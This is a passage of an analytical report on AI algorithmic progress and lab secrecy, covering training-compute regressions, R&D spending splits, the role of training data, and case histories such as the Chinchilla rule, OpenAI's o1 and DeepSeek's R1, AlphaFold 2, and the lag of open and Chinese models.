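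The starting model matters just as much. Llama 2 led the first period only among the models in the data. GPT-4 was already available when Meta released Llama 2, and Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about 27 times as many as Llama 2 70B. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, although they were much better. The 5,000-fold growth therefore measures the gap between a mid-sized open model and the largest closed one, rather than how fast the leading companies increased their training compute.

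Replacing the doubtful figures with Epoch AI's would not settle how efficient OpenAI is, because Epoch AI inferred the compute of many closed models, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, from their test scores. It drew curves through models with known compute and read off the compute that matched each score. This assumes that a closed model is about as efficient as the models used to draw the curve. If a secret doubled OpenAI's efficiency, Epoch AI would see a higher score and conclude that OpenAI had used more compute. When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2, a very efficient model, was 4.6 times too high. Anyone who used such figures to measure secret sauce would find very little, whether or not it existed. Only compute estimates based on chips, training time or cost can reveal an unusual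 advantage, and few closed models have them.

### Checks, and what the data exclude

Mertens and colleagues tested several other possible objections. One was that companies released their best models at different times, so grouping models into broad periods could make a developer look better because of its release dates. They replaced their three periods with quarters, and then with a smooth trend over months, and the developer effects hardly changed. This also answers part of Whitfill's criticism of the 2024 equation, which allowed no differences between developers. The rest still stands because companies choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

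The study also tested whether better methods had changed the value of extra compute, as they would if their gains depended on scale. The slope, β, rose from 0.64 in the first period to about 0.80 in the last, but the change was well within the margin of error. This is weak evidence against scale-dependent gains over these two years. β also differed between small and large models (1.10 and 0.47), which suggests that a single slope doesn't describe the data well. However, random errors in the compute figures for large closed models would flatten their slope, so the 0.47 may be partly an artefact. Other changes to the analysis made little difference, including using a different curve to convert scores and adding IBM, Mistral and Tencent to the list of main developers.

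To check whether the results depended on MMLU-Pro, the researchers repeated the analysis with 785 models on the hardest problems in a mathematics test called MATH. Compute again accounted for about three-quarters of the performance of the best models. Shared progress was 11x, compared with 7.5x on MMLU-Pro, and developer effects mattered somewhat more. The gap between a company's more and less efficient models was 186x, compared with 41x. The researchers suggest that some companies had concentrated on mathematics. If so, part of what looks like general efficiency comes from focusing on a particular subject, and a multiplier from one test doesn't carry over to another. Both tests have short answers that a computer can mark, and neither measures long tasks such as writing software.

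The study's most serious omission is reasoning models, whose training method OpenAI initially kept secret. The researchers excluded ten of these models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute the models use while answering. When the researchers included them, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, and attributes this to the new kind of post-training. The roughly tenfold saving that Epoch AI attributes to this method is larger than OpenAI's entire 2.2x advantage over Meta in the study's full sample, and the study's data capture almost none of it.

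The data end in March 2025, when the Hugging Face leaderboard closed. Reasoning models soon became the norm at the frontier, so the study's finding that scale dominated is strongest for the end of the period when most of a model's compute went into pre-training. Companies that have since spent more on reinforcement learning may have found methods that differ more between developers, and no comparable regression covers them. Epoch AI expects training compute to grow again once developers learn to use it productively in post-training. That would make scale more important, but this forecast about budgets doesn't measure developers' methods.

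## Where the money goes: experiments, data and people

A company's budget is indirect evidence about its methods. If a laboratory spends heavily to learn something, its managers presumably think they can't get it more cheaply from a published paper or a rival's former employee. Frontier developers spend most of their research money on computation, but they also pay large sums for data and a limited number of researchers.

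### Compute for experiments

A model's cost usually means the cost of its final training run, which produces the released version. Before that run, developers test ideas at various scales, use existing models to write training data, and train models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated for Epoch AI how three companies divided their compute spending between final runs and other R&D.

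The OpenAI figures come from documents that the company gave investors in September 2024 and that journalists saw. The documents put training compute at $3 billion for the year and research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, so it doubled the research figure, for a total of $5 billion. It estimated that the final runs for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the other models of that period cost about $500 million. The largest uncertainty is the cost of GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI calculated from the size of the cluster, the length of the run and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The estimate is $130 million with every factor at its low end and $1.2 billion, nearly a quarter of the $5 billion, with every factor at its high end.

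MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the operations in each final run and convert them into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

Chip speed here means theoretical operations per hour, and utilisation is the share of that speed the chips achieve, which Denain and Wu took to be 15% to 35% in pre-training. The formula works reasonably well for DeepSeek-V3, whose costs are known. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the model's 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations would take 3.7 million chip-hours and cost $7.4 million. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours and about $6 million.

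| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share for final runs | Other research compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

These shares measure spending rather than computing operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers wait for results or fix failed jobs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware the company owns, which makes its share for final runs look too high.

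The pattern seems to have continued since. OpenAI's research compute grew to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, although GPT-5 very likely used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5 had. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) lists compute as the company's biggest expense, at $8.95 billion for the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this paid for training, research and the company's own use of Claude, about five times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic doesn't disclose the split, so outsiders can't tell how much of it was search.

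### What a rival could save

If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor that already knows what works can skip most of the cost. On the 2024 figures, a rival with OpenAI's finished recipes could have trained the same models for about $500 million instead of $5 billion. This tenfold saving is an upper limit, because some of the other $4.5 billion paid for synthetic training data, which the rival would have to generate again or steal, and some paid for research on later models. The saving is also in total development cost, so it can't be compared directly with Aschenbrenner's 10x in training compute.

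In principle, OpenAI could have put all $5 billion into final runs using the methods it already had. Spending 90% on research instead produces better models only if the research makes the remaining compute more than ten times as effective. The break-even point must be lower in practice, because the findings also improve later and larger training runs, and because OpenAI could hardly have rented a cluster ten times larger in 2024. Still, a company that divides its budget this way must expect its experiments to make its compute much more effective, at least over several years.

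The same reasoning, applied to companies behind the frontier, counts against easy copying. MiniMax would need a multiplier of about 4 to justify how it divides its spending, and Z.ai about 8. If these companies had learned what worked from papers, rumours and new employees, they could have put nearly all their compute into final runs. Epoch AI concludes that companies that learn from the leaders still need experiments. A follower must check that a method works with its own data and chips.

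The same table could also mean that followers can search with far less money because the leaders have already ruled out the expensive mistakes. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on compute outside its final runs, about 24 times as much as Z.ai (roughly $190 million) and 41 times as much as MiniMax (roughly $110 million). But the followers also train much smaller models, whose experiments cost less. A fair test would compare what two companies spent to develop equally good models, and the published accounts don't allow that comparison.

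MiniMax's lower ratio is weaker evidence of learning from others than it looks. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of its estimated spending on final runs, and that model's estimate ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final runs falls to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's. This understates the true share because Denain and Wu couldn't also subtract the research that went into Hailuo. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. If that is true, MiniMax may have saved on experiments by obtaining a rival's outputs, which doesn't require knowing the rival's methods.

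### The argument that most of the progress is data

Laboratories also run experiments to find better training data, and some researchers think better data produced most of the gains. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters attribute to algorithms any gains that compute doesn't explain, when much of that progress came from data. In his account, developers changed the core architecture and training methods very little between 2022 and 2024, but bought more compute and replaced nearly uncurated web pages with material aimed at the tasks they wanted models to perform.

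His main example compares Llama 2 with Qwen3, which Alibaba released about two years later. He considers their architecture and training set-up practically identical, and he attributes almost all of Qwen3's far better performance to its data. Alibaba trained it on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages. Estimates of training compute give his view some support, since Qwen3-30B-A3B, the small model in MIRI's comparison, took about as many operations to train as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. But that version of Qwen3 is a mixture of experts and also had training in reasoning, so data can't be the only difference.

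Millidge compares Llama 2 to a child from the jungle who wanders into an exam, and Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared it for that exam since birth. The prepared child does far better without being any cleverer. The comparison supports the importance of data, but it weakens the case for rapid progress just as much. Millidge thinks companies chose to train for useful skills, and that the skills they neglected, such as recalling old forum posts, hardly matter.

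He describes his evidence as experience in the field and "theoretically just vibes". He also lists exceptions, the largest being reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, though he thinks better data partly explains its success too. The technique rewards a model for correct answers, so a model that never gets one right has nothing to learn from. It began to work well once pre-trained models could answer correctly some of the time.

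Millidge proposes an experiment to settle the question. Researchers would train four models with the same amount of compute, using a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on 2022 data and on 2025 data. If the old recipe with the new data came close to the best result, as he would bet, he would be right. But the answer would depend on the test. A model trained on curated mathematics might do worse at predicting ordinary web text, which is how the laboratory experiments on Transformers measured progress. And if reinforcement learning needs good data before it helps at all, no single number could divide the credit between the two.

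Anson Ho, whose estimates Millidge's argument reinterprets, partly agrees. In a piece published by Epoch AI, he writes that the strongest evidence concerns synthetic data and distillation. He also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than methods whose value grows with scale. But he has doubts because several studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

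Spending on data strengthens the argument. Surge AI and Scale AI, which sell training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025, most of it from large AI laboratories as far as Millidge could tell. Mercor, which recruits professionals such as radiologists, lawyers and biotechnology researchers to produce training material, has reached about $1 billion in annual revenue. Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have billions of dollars in data-related costs. These sums are well below what the companies spend on compute, but developers would not pay them if they could get equally good material from the web.

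### Whether a dataset is an insight

By the definition used so far, knowing which data to use is an algorithmic insight, because it is knowledge about how to train models. A laboratory that finds the best ratio of code to web text can keep that ratio secret as easily as a change to the architecture. The dataset is a separate product, so Microsoft could publish the idea behind its Phi models without releasing the textbook-like training data.

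Reinforcement-learning environments are simulated settings in which a model practises a task and software scores the result. According to Millidge, developers order exact replicas of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon, along with simulated browsers, terminals and file systems, and pay people to record how they do typical tasks in them. A departing employee could explain in one sentence the idea of training a model on copies of popular websites, but the new employer would need months and a lot of money to rebuild the copies, the scoring software and the thousands of recorded sessions.

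Data spreads more slowly than ideas passed on in conversation, but it is easier to steal whole. A thief can use a copied dataset without understanding why it works, but may lack the skill to use copied notes on a training method. The spread of data also depends on suppliers, because a company that sells to several laboratories may know what each is training for, which few people inside any one laboratory know.

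In 2026 Mercor became an example of both risks, though much of the story is still alleged. On 30 March the cybercrime group Lapsus$ claimed that it had stolen four terabytes from the company, including candidates' profiles, video interviews with experts, source code and other proprietary information. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports an alleged asking price of $1 million for a non-exclusive copy. Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so if the files contained the work of many projects, a buyer would get it for a tiny fraction of its cost.

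Nobody has established that the Mercor breach exposed how laboratories develop their models. Kannegieter acknowledges that it is unclear how much finished training data or information about laboratories' processes leaked, as opposed to the experts' personal details. The low price of the stolen data doesn't settle the question, because thieves may sell data cheaply either because they can sell it many times or because it has little value. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because it feared that the breach had exposed how Meta develops its models. The pause shows that Meta thought a supplier could hold such information, but not that anyone obtained it.

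### What the salaries pay for

Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month, paid 14 times a year, or $100,000 to $200,000 annually. Epoch AI estimates that the American salaries are about twice the Chinese ones even after adjusting for purchasing power. But its dollar amounts for DeepSeek match the market exchange rate, and prices in China are lower, so the gap in living standards may be smaller.

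These salaries are a poor measure of what secrets are worth. A junior researcher straight from university brings no methods from other laboratories. The company is paying for ability, for the chance that this person will find the next method, and to keep a competitor from hiring them. Part of the difference must also come from how much money American laboratories have raised. Salaries for senior researchers who move between laboratories are better evidence, because these researchers also know what their last employer tried, but outsiders can't tell how much of the pay is for that knowledge and how much is for talent.

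Meta made the most expensive attempt to advance by hiring. In 2025 it created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, who had run Scale AI. VibeCodeHQ's *Meta Ships Muse Spark, the First Model From Alexandr Wang's Superintelligence Lab* (2026), a blog post, puts the cost of bringing him over at $14.3 billion. The money also bought Meta a large stake in Scale AI, so it was not all paid for Wang's knowledge. Notably, though, Meta chose the head of a data supplier. It also set up a separate unit to work with Wang's group on what an internal memo, quoted by Fortune (2026), called "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster."

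The group's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it rebuilt its pre-training over nine months, changing the architecture, optimization and data curation, and can now match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta measured the gain on a series of small models, much as academic researchers do.

A tenfold gain in nine months is consistent with the new staff having brought valuable methods, but it is also close to what ordinary progress would produce. Maverick was a year old by then, and Ho's best guess for the whole field is a tenfold gain each year, though most other estimates are lower. Meta may also have started well behind, as the MIT regression for large models implied, and a developer in that position can gain a lot from public methods. DeepSeek had published much of its recipe before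 Meta began the rebuild.

Outsiders can't check the tenfold figure. *Life After Llama* lists Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed, so the only evidence is Meta's, and it comes from small models. Meta also says Muse Spark is much more efficient than the leading base models "available for comparison". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the base models behind their products, so this comparison probably leaves out the companies whose know-how Meta most wanted.

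Independent tests show that Meta largely caught up. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, said that Muse Spark closed the gap to the frontier in a single release, The Decoder reports. But the model was weaker at agentic work tasks, scoring 1,427 on one benchmark, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1,648 and GPT-5.4 at 1,676. Purchased environments and recordings of human work should matter most for these tasks, so the weakness is consistent with the idea that researchers can bring methods to a new employer faster than the employer can build the data, though one model is very little evidence. Meta also had far more compute than most companies that try to catch up, and without it the same people might have achieved much less.

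### Algorithms, data and engineering in one budget

Compute is by far the largest expense. OpenAI spent a projected $9 billion on research compute in 2025, several times the revenue that any one data supplier earned from all its customers. Pay is harder to estimate. Amodei said he managed 2,500 people in early 2026. If they all earned a junior researcher's $350,000, Anthropic's payroll would be about $0.9 billion a year, compared with at least $5.9 billion of compute for research and internal use in six months. Shares granted to senior staff could make the payroll much larger.

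These categories don't correspond to algorithms, data and engineering, however. The compute budget covers generating synthetic data, comparing data mixtures, experimenting with architectures, and failed jobs that reveal nothing about training. A salary may go to someone who invents methods, writes environments or keeps a cluster running. People who think data explains most progress and people who credit algorithms could both cite the same $4.5 billion of OpenAI's 2024 spending as evidence.

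Engineering can be valued a little more directly, because it changes the price of a training run without changing the number of operations. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15% to 35%, and a run at the bottom of that range costs 2.3 times as much as one at the top. A team that could raise a company's utilisation from 15% to 35% would save as much money as one of Amodei's medium-sized discoveries. Much of this skill is experience with particular chips and networks, so another company couldn't get it from a leaked recipe.

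The large budgets for experiments show that the findings are valuable, but not that they stay exclusive to the company that paid for them. OpenAI and Anthropic can't buy results from each other, so each may spend billions discovering many of the same things. Even if each discovery gave a lead of only a few months, both would have good reason to keep searching, because a company that stopped would fall further behind with each discovery it missed.

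## Methods that were kept private, and how long that lasted

Laboratories rarely announce when they found a method, so outsiders can estimate how long rivals went without it in only a few cases, where part of the history has become public. The best-documented cases are the rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, the training behind OpenAI's first reasoning model, and DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In each case, it is harder to tell when the secrecy began than when it ended.

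### The Chinchilla rule

In March 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule, which corrected OpenAI's earlier advice to put most extra compute into a larger model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion but trained on much more text, and it outperformed both GPT-3 and Gopher. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the rule cut the compute needed for 2023 training runs by a factor of 3.7.

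According to Shlegeris, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the rule before DeepMind published it. He doesn't say when they learned it or how he found out. Some circumstantial evidence supports him in OpenAI's case. In the second half of 2021, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an online meeting of about 250 people that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would need significantly more compute. A model of the same size can use much more compute only by training on much more text, which is what DeepMind recommended about half a year later.

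These remarks are second-hand. The Decoder's *OpenAI: First insights into GPT-4 and the possible AI future* took them from an attendee's online summary, which was removed at Altman's request. The remarks also described a plan that could change. Altman said GPT-4 would handle only text, but the released model also accepts images.

*Is the scaling race finally on*, a blog post from the week after DeepMind's paper, called it very likely that OpenAI had noticed at least part of the problem with its own rule. OpenAI's published advice favoured larger models, yet the company had stopped enlarging them and was spending its compute on improving its language models for customers. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to stop enlarging its models, because smaller ones are cheaper to run and it had recently begun selling access to GPT-3.

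If OpenAI knew the rule, it probably learned it between the release of GPT-3 in May 2020 and Altman's remarks, because GPT-3 was badly unbalanced by that rule. OpenAI would then have had the insight for 6 to 22 months before DeepMind published. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and may have brought the insight with them. DeepMind found the rule independently, but only after training Gopher the inefficient way. Everyone else learned it from DeepMind's paper. By then, according to the blog post, many competitors had used part of their compute on oversized, undertrained models.

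### Reasoning models

OpenAI's method for training reasoning models is the clearest example of a major secret, and OpenAI seems to have had it for at least ten months before releasing a product that used it.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* mentions reports that OpenAI had worked on reasoning models since 2023. Three of the researchers described the work on a podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Brown said that o1 took years of research, much of which failed. Lightman had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, partly with specialized systems. Then a model trained with the new method scored higher than any of those systems. When it got stuck, it wrote that it had made a mistake, went back and tried another path, which he had not expected from a language model.

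The first public sign came in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Two unnamed sources told Reuters about a secret project called Q* that could solve grade-school mathematics problems, and said researchers had warned the board about it in a letter (Hetzner, *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, 2023). One source added that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had acknowledged both the project and the letter in a memo to staff. Another source told The Verge that the board never received the letter (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI board's ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough*, 2023). That dispute does not bear on whether the project existed, but the link between Q* and o1 depends on leaks.

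OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) disclosed that the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and that results kept improving with more of this training and more time to think. It did not describe the algorithm, the rewards or the data. The announcement included o1-preview's reasoning on several problems, but users of the product would see only a summary. OpenAI's reasons for hiding the full reasoning included competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning.

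Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement, and thought this plausible. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the announcement and less than seven weeks after OpenAI released the full version of o1, DeepSeek released R1, which had very similar benchmark scores to o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the model was trained. DeepSeek also published the weights, including those of R1-Zero, which went through reinforcement learning without first imitating worked examples, and of six smaller models distilled from R1.

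Small groups could then try the method. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists several attempts, including Hugging Face's Open-R1, which set out to reproduce the whole training process, and TinyZero, a low-cost version from the University of California, Berkeley. DeepSeek had released weights and code for running its models, but the replicators still had to assemble datasets and design rewards, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys the different ways they did so. One project, DeepScaleR, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 mathematics problems and reached 43.1% on the 2024 AIME. The first paper describes this as beating o1-preview, but OpenAI reported 44.6% for o1-preview on a single attempt. Within months of the method's publication, a small model had roughly matched OpenAI's first reasoning product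 on one exam.

### What the reasoning method was worth

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more training compute would have been needed to match the gains from reasoning training. It fits a curve relating training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's earlier models. Based on that curve, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Across several tests and models, the central estimate was about 10x, within a range of 1x to 100x. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the models' compute.

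Part of this gain comes from the model thinking longer when it answers, rather than from the training. For Anthropic's models, Epoch AI judged that the two contributed roughly equally. If so, the training alone would account for about 3x of a 10x gain, though longer thinking probably helps only in a model trained to use it. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement. The method therefore helped a great deal in mathematics and science and much less in tasks such as creative writing, where answers are hard to score automatically.

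DeepSeek's success does not show that it had a better version of the method. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and o1 about 4 × 10²⁵, but calls the o1 figure speculative. The o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the later training. It is also uncertain because Epoch AI inferred GPT-4o's compute from its test scores. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) repeats the common description of R1 as comparable to o1 with far less compute, but most of the estimated tenfold difference is in pre-training.

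OpenAI had kept o1's reinforcement learning secret, and nobody outside the company knows how much compute it took. For R1, Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 6 × 10²³ operations, costing around $1 million, or about 20% of what it cost to pre-train the underlying model. OpenAI's model was probably larger, which would make each token more expensive. DeepSeek may have been more efficient because it had fewer chips, or OpenAI may have been more efficient because it had more experience.

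### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is a useful comparison because outside researchers tried to rebuild it before DeepMind explained how it worked. DeepMind demonstrated the system in November 2020 at CASP14, a competition to predict protein structures that have not yet been made public, and published the full method on 15 July 2021. On the same day, a small academic team published RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's performance.

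According to Epoch AI, the academics knew that AlphaFold 2 predicted a structure directly from a set of related protein sequences, used attention (the main mechanism in the Transformer), and had a component whose predictions did not depend on the protein's orientation. They did not know the detailed architecture, the loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces) or the other training techniques.

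RoseTTAFold recovered most of AlphaFold 2's performance within about seven months, working from an outline of the method. On a measure of how closely predicted shapes match the real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on the CASP14 proteins and AlphaFold 2 about 90, according to numbers Epoch AI read off a chart. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations and AlphaFold 2 about 3 × 10²¹, so more compute might have narrowed the gap, although Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 was the more efficient system. Some of the gap probably depended on unpublished details, which became public in DeepMind's paper.

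A university group would find a frontier language model much harder to copy than AlphaFold 2. Training AlphaFold 2 took less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI guesses was used for o1, so a university group could train a rival system. DeepMind also intended to publish its method, and a company that planned to keep its method private for good might have revealed less at the competition.

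### A disappointing result

Shlegeris gives a more recent example of private knowledge, about the limits of a method. Developers had begun using reinforcement learning to train agents on tasks with many steps, and some people expected enormous capability gains from doing much more of it. He thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that this would not be enough. He gives no dates but says the fact is now fairly visible to the public.

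OpenAI probably learned this early because it spent money on the necessary compute early. It used ten times as much compute to train o3 as it had for o1, and released o3 four months after o1. Epoch AI takes the tenfold figure to mean reasoning training alone. The first company to train at a given scale is the first to see the results, but a rival can learn the same thing by training at that scale itself. Someone who could tell the rival the results in advance would save it the cost of the run, as with failed pre-training experiments.

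### Why a working example speeds up copying

Epoch AI calls the effect of a visible breakthrough the "four minute mile", after the popular belief that runners found it easier to break four minutes once Roger Bannister had done it in 1954. When one laboratory shows that something works, the others know that research in that direction will produce results. OpenAI's managers had to keep funding research on reasoning through years of setbacks without that assurance.

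Knowing which idea worked can save a rival months of testing. Suppose a laboratory has ten promising ideas, only one of which works, and each takes two months to test. If it tests them one at a time in random order, it will take eleven months on average to find the right one. A rival that knows which idea worked needs two months, even if it has to rediscover every detail. The o1 announcement identified the idea (reinforcement learning on chains of thought), and the outline of AlphaFold 2 did much the same for the academics.

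Rivals were also well prepared for o1. They already had strong pre-trained models, and Sequoia's introduction to its podcast describes combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning used in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a long-standing goal of many leading laboratories. The new training stage was cheap, as Amodei had pointed out, especially for followers that could start from another model's reasoning. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on examples generated by R1, then used about 10²³ operations for reinforcement learning, less than 1% of the number used to pre-train the original base model. Epoch AI considers its scores comparable to those of R1 and o1. Microsoft used even less computation for Phi-4-reasoning, which trained on examples from OpenAI's o3-mini.

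A method that requires a new pre-training run takes longer to copy. Epoch AI notes that even a company that understood a rival's innovations on the day of release might need another three months to train a model with them. Existing tools can shorten the preparation. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, a study of how models like GPT-3 spread, found that open-source software for large training runs noticeably sped up that spread. Nvidia published one such package, Megatron-LM, in September 2019, before GPT-3 existed.

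Unlike o1, the Chinchilla rule had no public demonstration to set off a race. Users readily notice a new ability, but they can't easily detect a method that only makes training cheaper. In 2021, people using OpenAI's models could not tell that the company was changing how it divided its compute between model size and training data, and Altman's remarks about GPT-4 were easy to read as a comment on parameter counts. Such methods may stay exclusive longer than a breakthrough like o1, even when they are simpler.

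### From the first result to the first copy

The four months between o1 and R1 measure how quickly a rival copied a released model, but they leave out the time when OpenAI had the method and nobody else knew that it worked. OpenAI could already use the method in its own research and to prepare its next model, so the exclusive period should start with the first private result.

| Method | First private result | First public evidence | First known copy or equivalent | Time from public evidence | Time from private result |
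|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla rule | Between May 2020 and late 2021, if OpenAI had it | March 2022 | March 2022, DeepMind's own discovery | None | 6–22 months |
| Reasoning training | An early version by November 2023 | September 2024 | January 2025, DeepSeek | 4 months | At least 14 months |
| AlphaFold 2 | Before November 2020 | November 2020 | July 2021, incomplete | About 7 months | More than 7 months |

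The 14-month figure for reasoning starts from the reports about Q*, which at the time could reportedly do only grade-school mathematics. OpenAI may have needed most of the next ten months to turn that result into o1. Shlegeris writes that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, which treats the early result and the finished model as the same thing. But Q* must have existed for some time before Reuters heard of it.

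The end of the period is also uncertain, because a rival may have a method long before it releases anything. DeepMind matched or surpassed GPT-3 with Gopher by December 2020, about seven months after OpenAI published its paper, but announced Gopher only a year later. Judging by publications, DeepMind appeared to be a year and a half behind. If the story about Anthropic is true, OpenAI's exclusive period for reasoning ended in about September 2024, not January 2025. Anthropic released its first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so its visible lag would be about ten times its actual lag.

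The closest any of these cases comes to Aschenbrenner's lower figure is a multiplier of about 10, which lasted between 10 and 14 months from the first private result. This shows that a secret can be that large, but it lasted much less than the years of exclusive progress he assumed, although one leading company had it and several very capable rivals were looking for the same thing.

The time between a private result and its release may be shrinking. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and Shlegeris doubts that competition would allow such a delay now. Companies can also reveal results without releasing a model. When he wrote in 2026, Anthropic did not plan to release its Mythos model, but a month after it began using the model internally, it had published evaluation results that showed rivals what was possible.

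### Secrets that have not come out

Outsiders can date a secret only after someone publishes it, copies it or talks about it, so the known cases leave out the secrets that have lasted longest. Suppose laboratories made ten discoveries three years ago, of which five came out after six months and five are still private. Averaging the known cases would give six months, but the average for all ten would already be 21 months and still rising.

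Some methods have stayed private for a long time. Shlegeris says that very little is publicly known about how frontier companies do character training, which shapes an AI assistant's values and manner. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training recipe. Rivals have since built much better models with similar amounts of compute, so the recipe probably no longer gives OpenAI an advantage, whether or not anyone has rediscovered it.

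The known cases could also make secrets look more durable than they are. If several laboratories find the same small improvement within weeks of each other, nobody will remember it as a secret. Amodei's description of frequent discoveries worth about 1.2x suggests that there are many such improvements, yet the few cases with a recorded history are all large ones. Large discoveries attract more imitators, but people also guard them carefully and journalists investigate them because they matter more, so their histories are a poor guide to how long an ordinary discovery stays secret.

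Shlegeris suspects that there are fewer important secrets now than in the days of Chinchilla and the first reasoning models. He also thinks that the frontier companies have little knowledge in common that the public lacks, "as far as we know". The qualification matters because outsiders would probably hear about a widely discussed secret, but probably not about one kept within a small team.

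## How far behind open and Chinese models are, given their compute

Outsiders rarely learn when a rival discovered a method, but they can see how long it took to release a model as good as the leader's. That delay is the best public evidence of how long a lead lasts. Most measurements of it cover open-weight models and Chinese models, two groups that largely overlap. Their developers have far less compute than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If they stay close anyway, the leaders' private methods may matter little, or the followers may have a way to do without them.

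### The measured lags

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes between backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leaders' models were as good as the follower's model is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level. Published figures are usually backward-looking, because forward-looking ones require a forecast.

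Epoch AI measures the backward-looking gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, compared with the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

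The test is lenient toward open models. The researchers recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When they required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, with a range of 151 to 161. When ranges overlap this much, an open model can easily meet the 5% threshold.

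The score gap looks larger than the time gap. It averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

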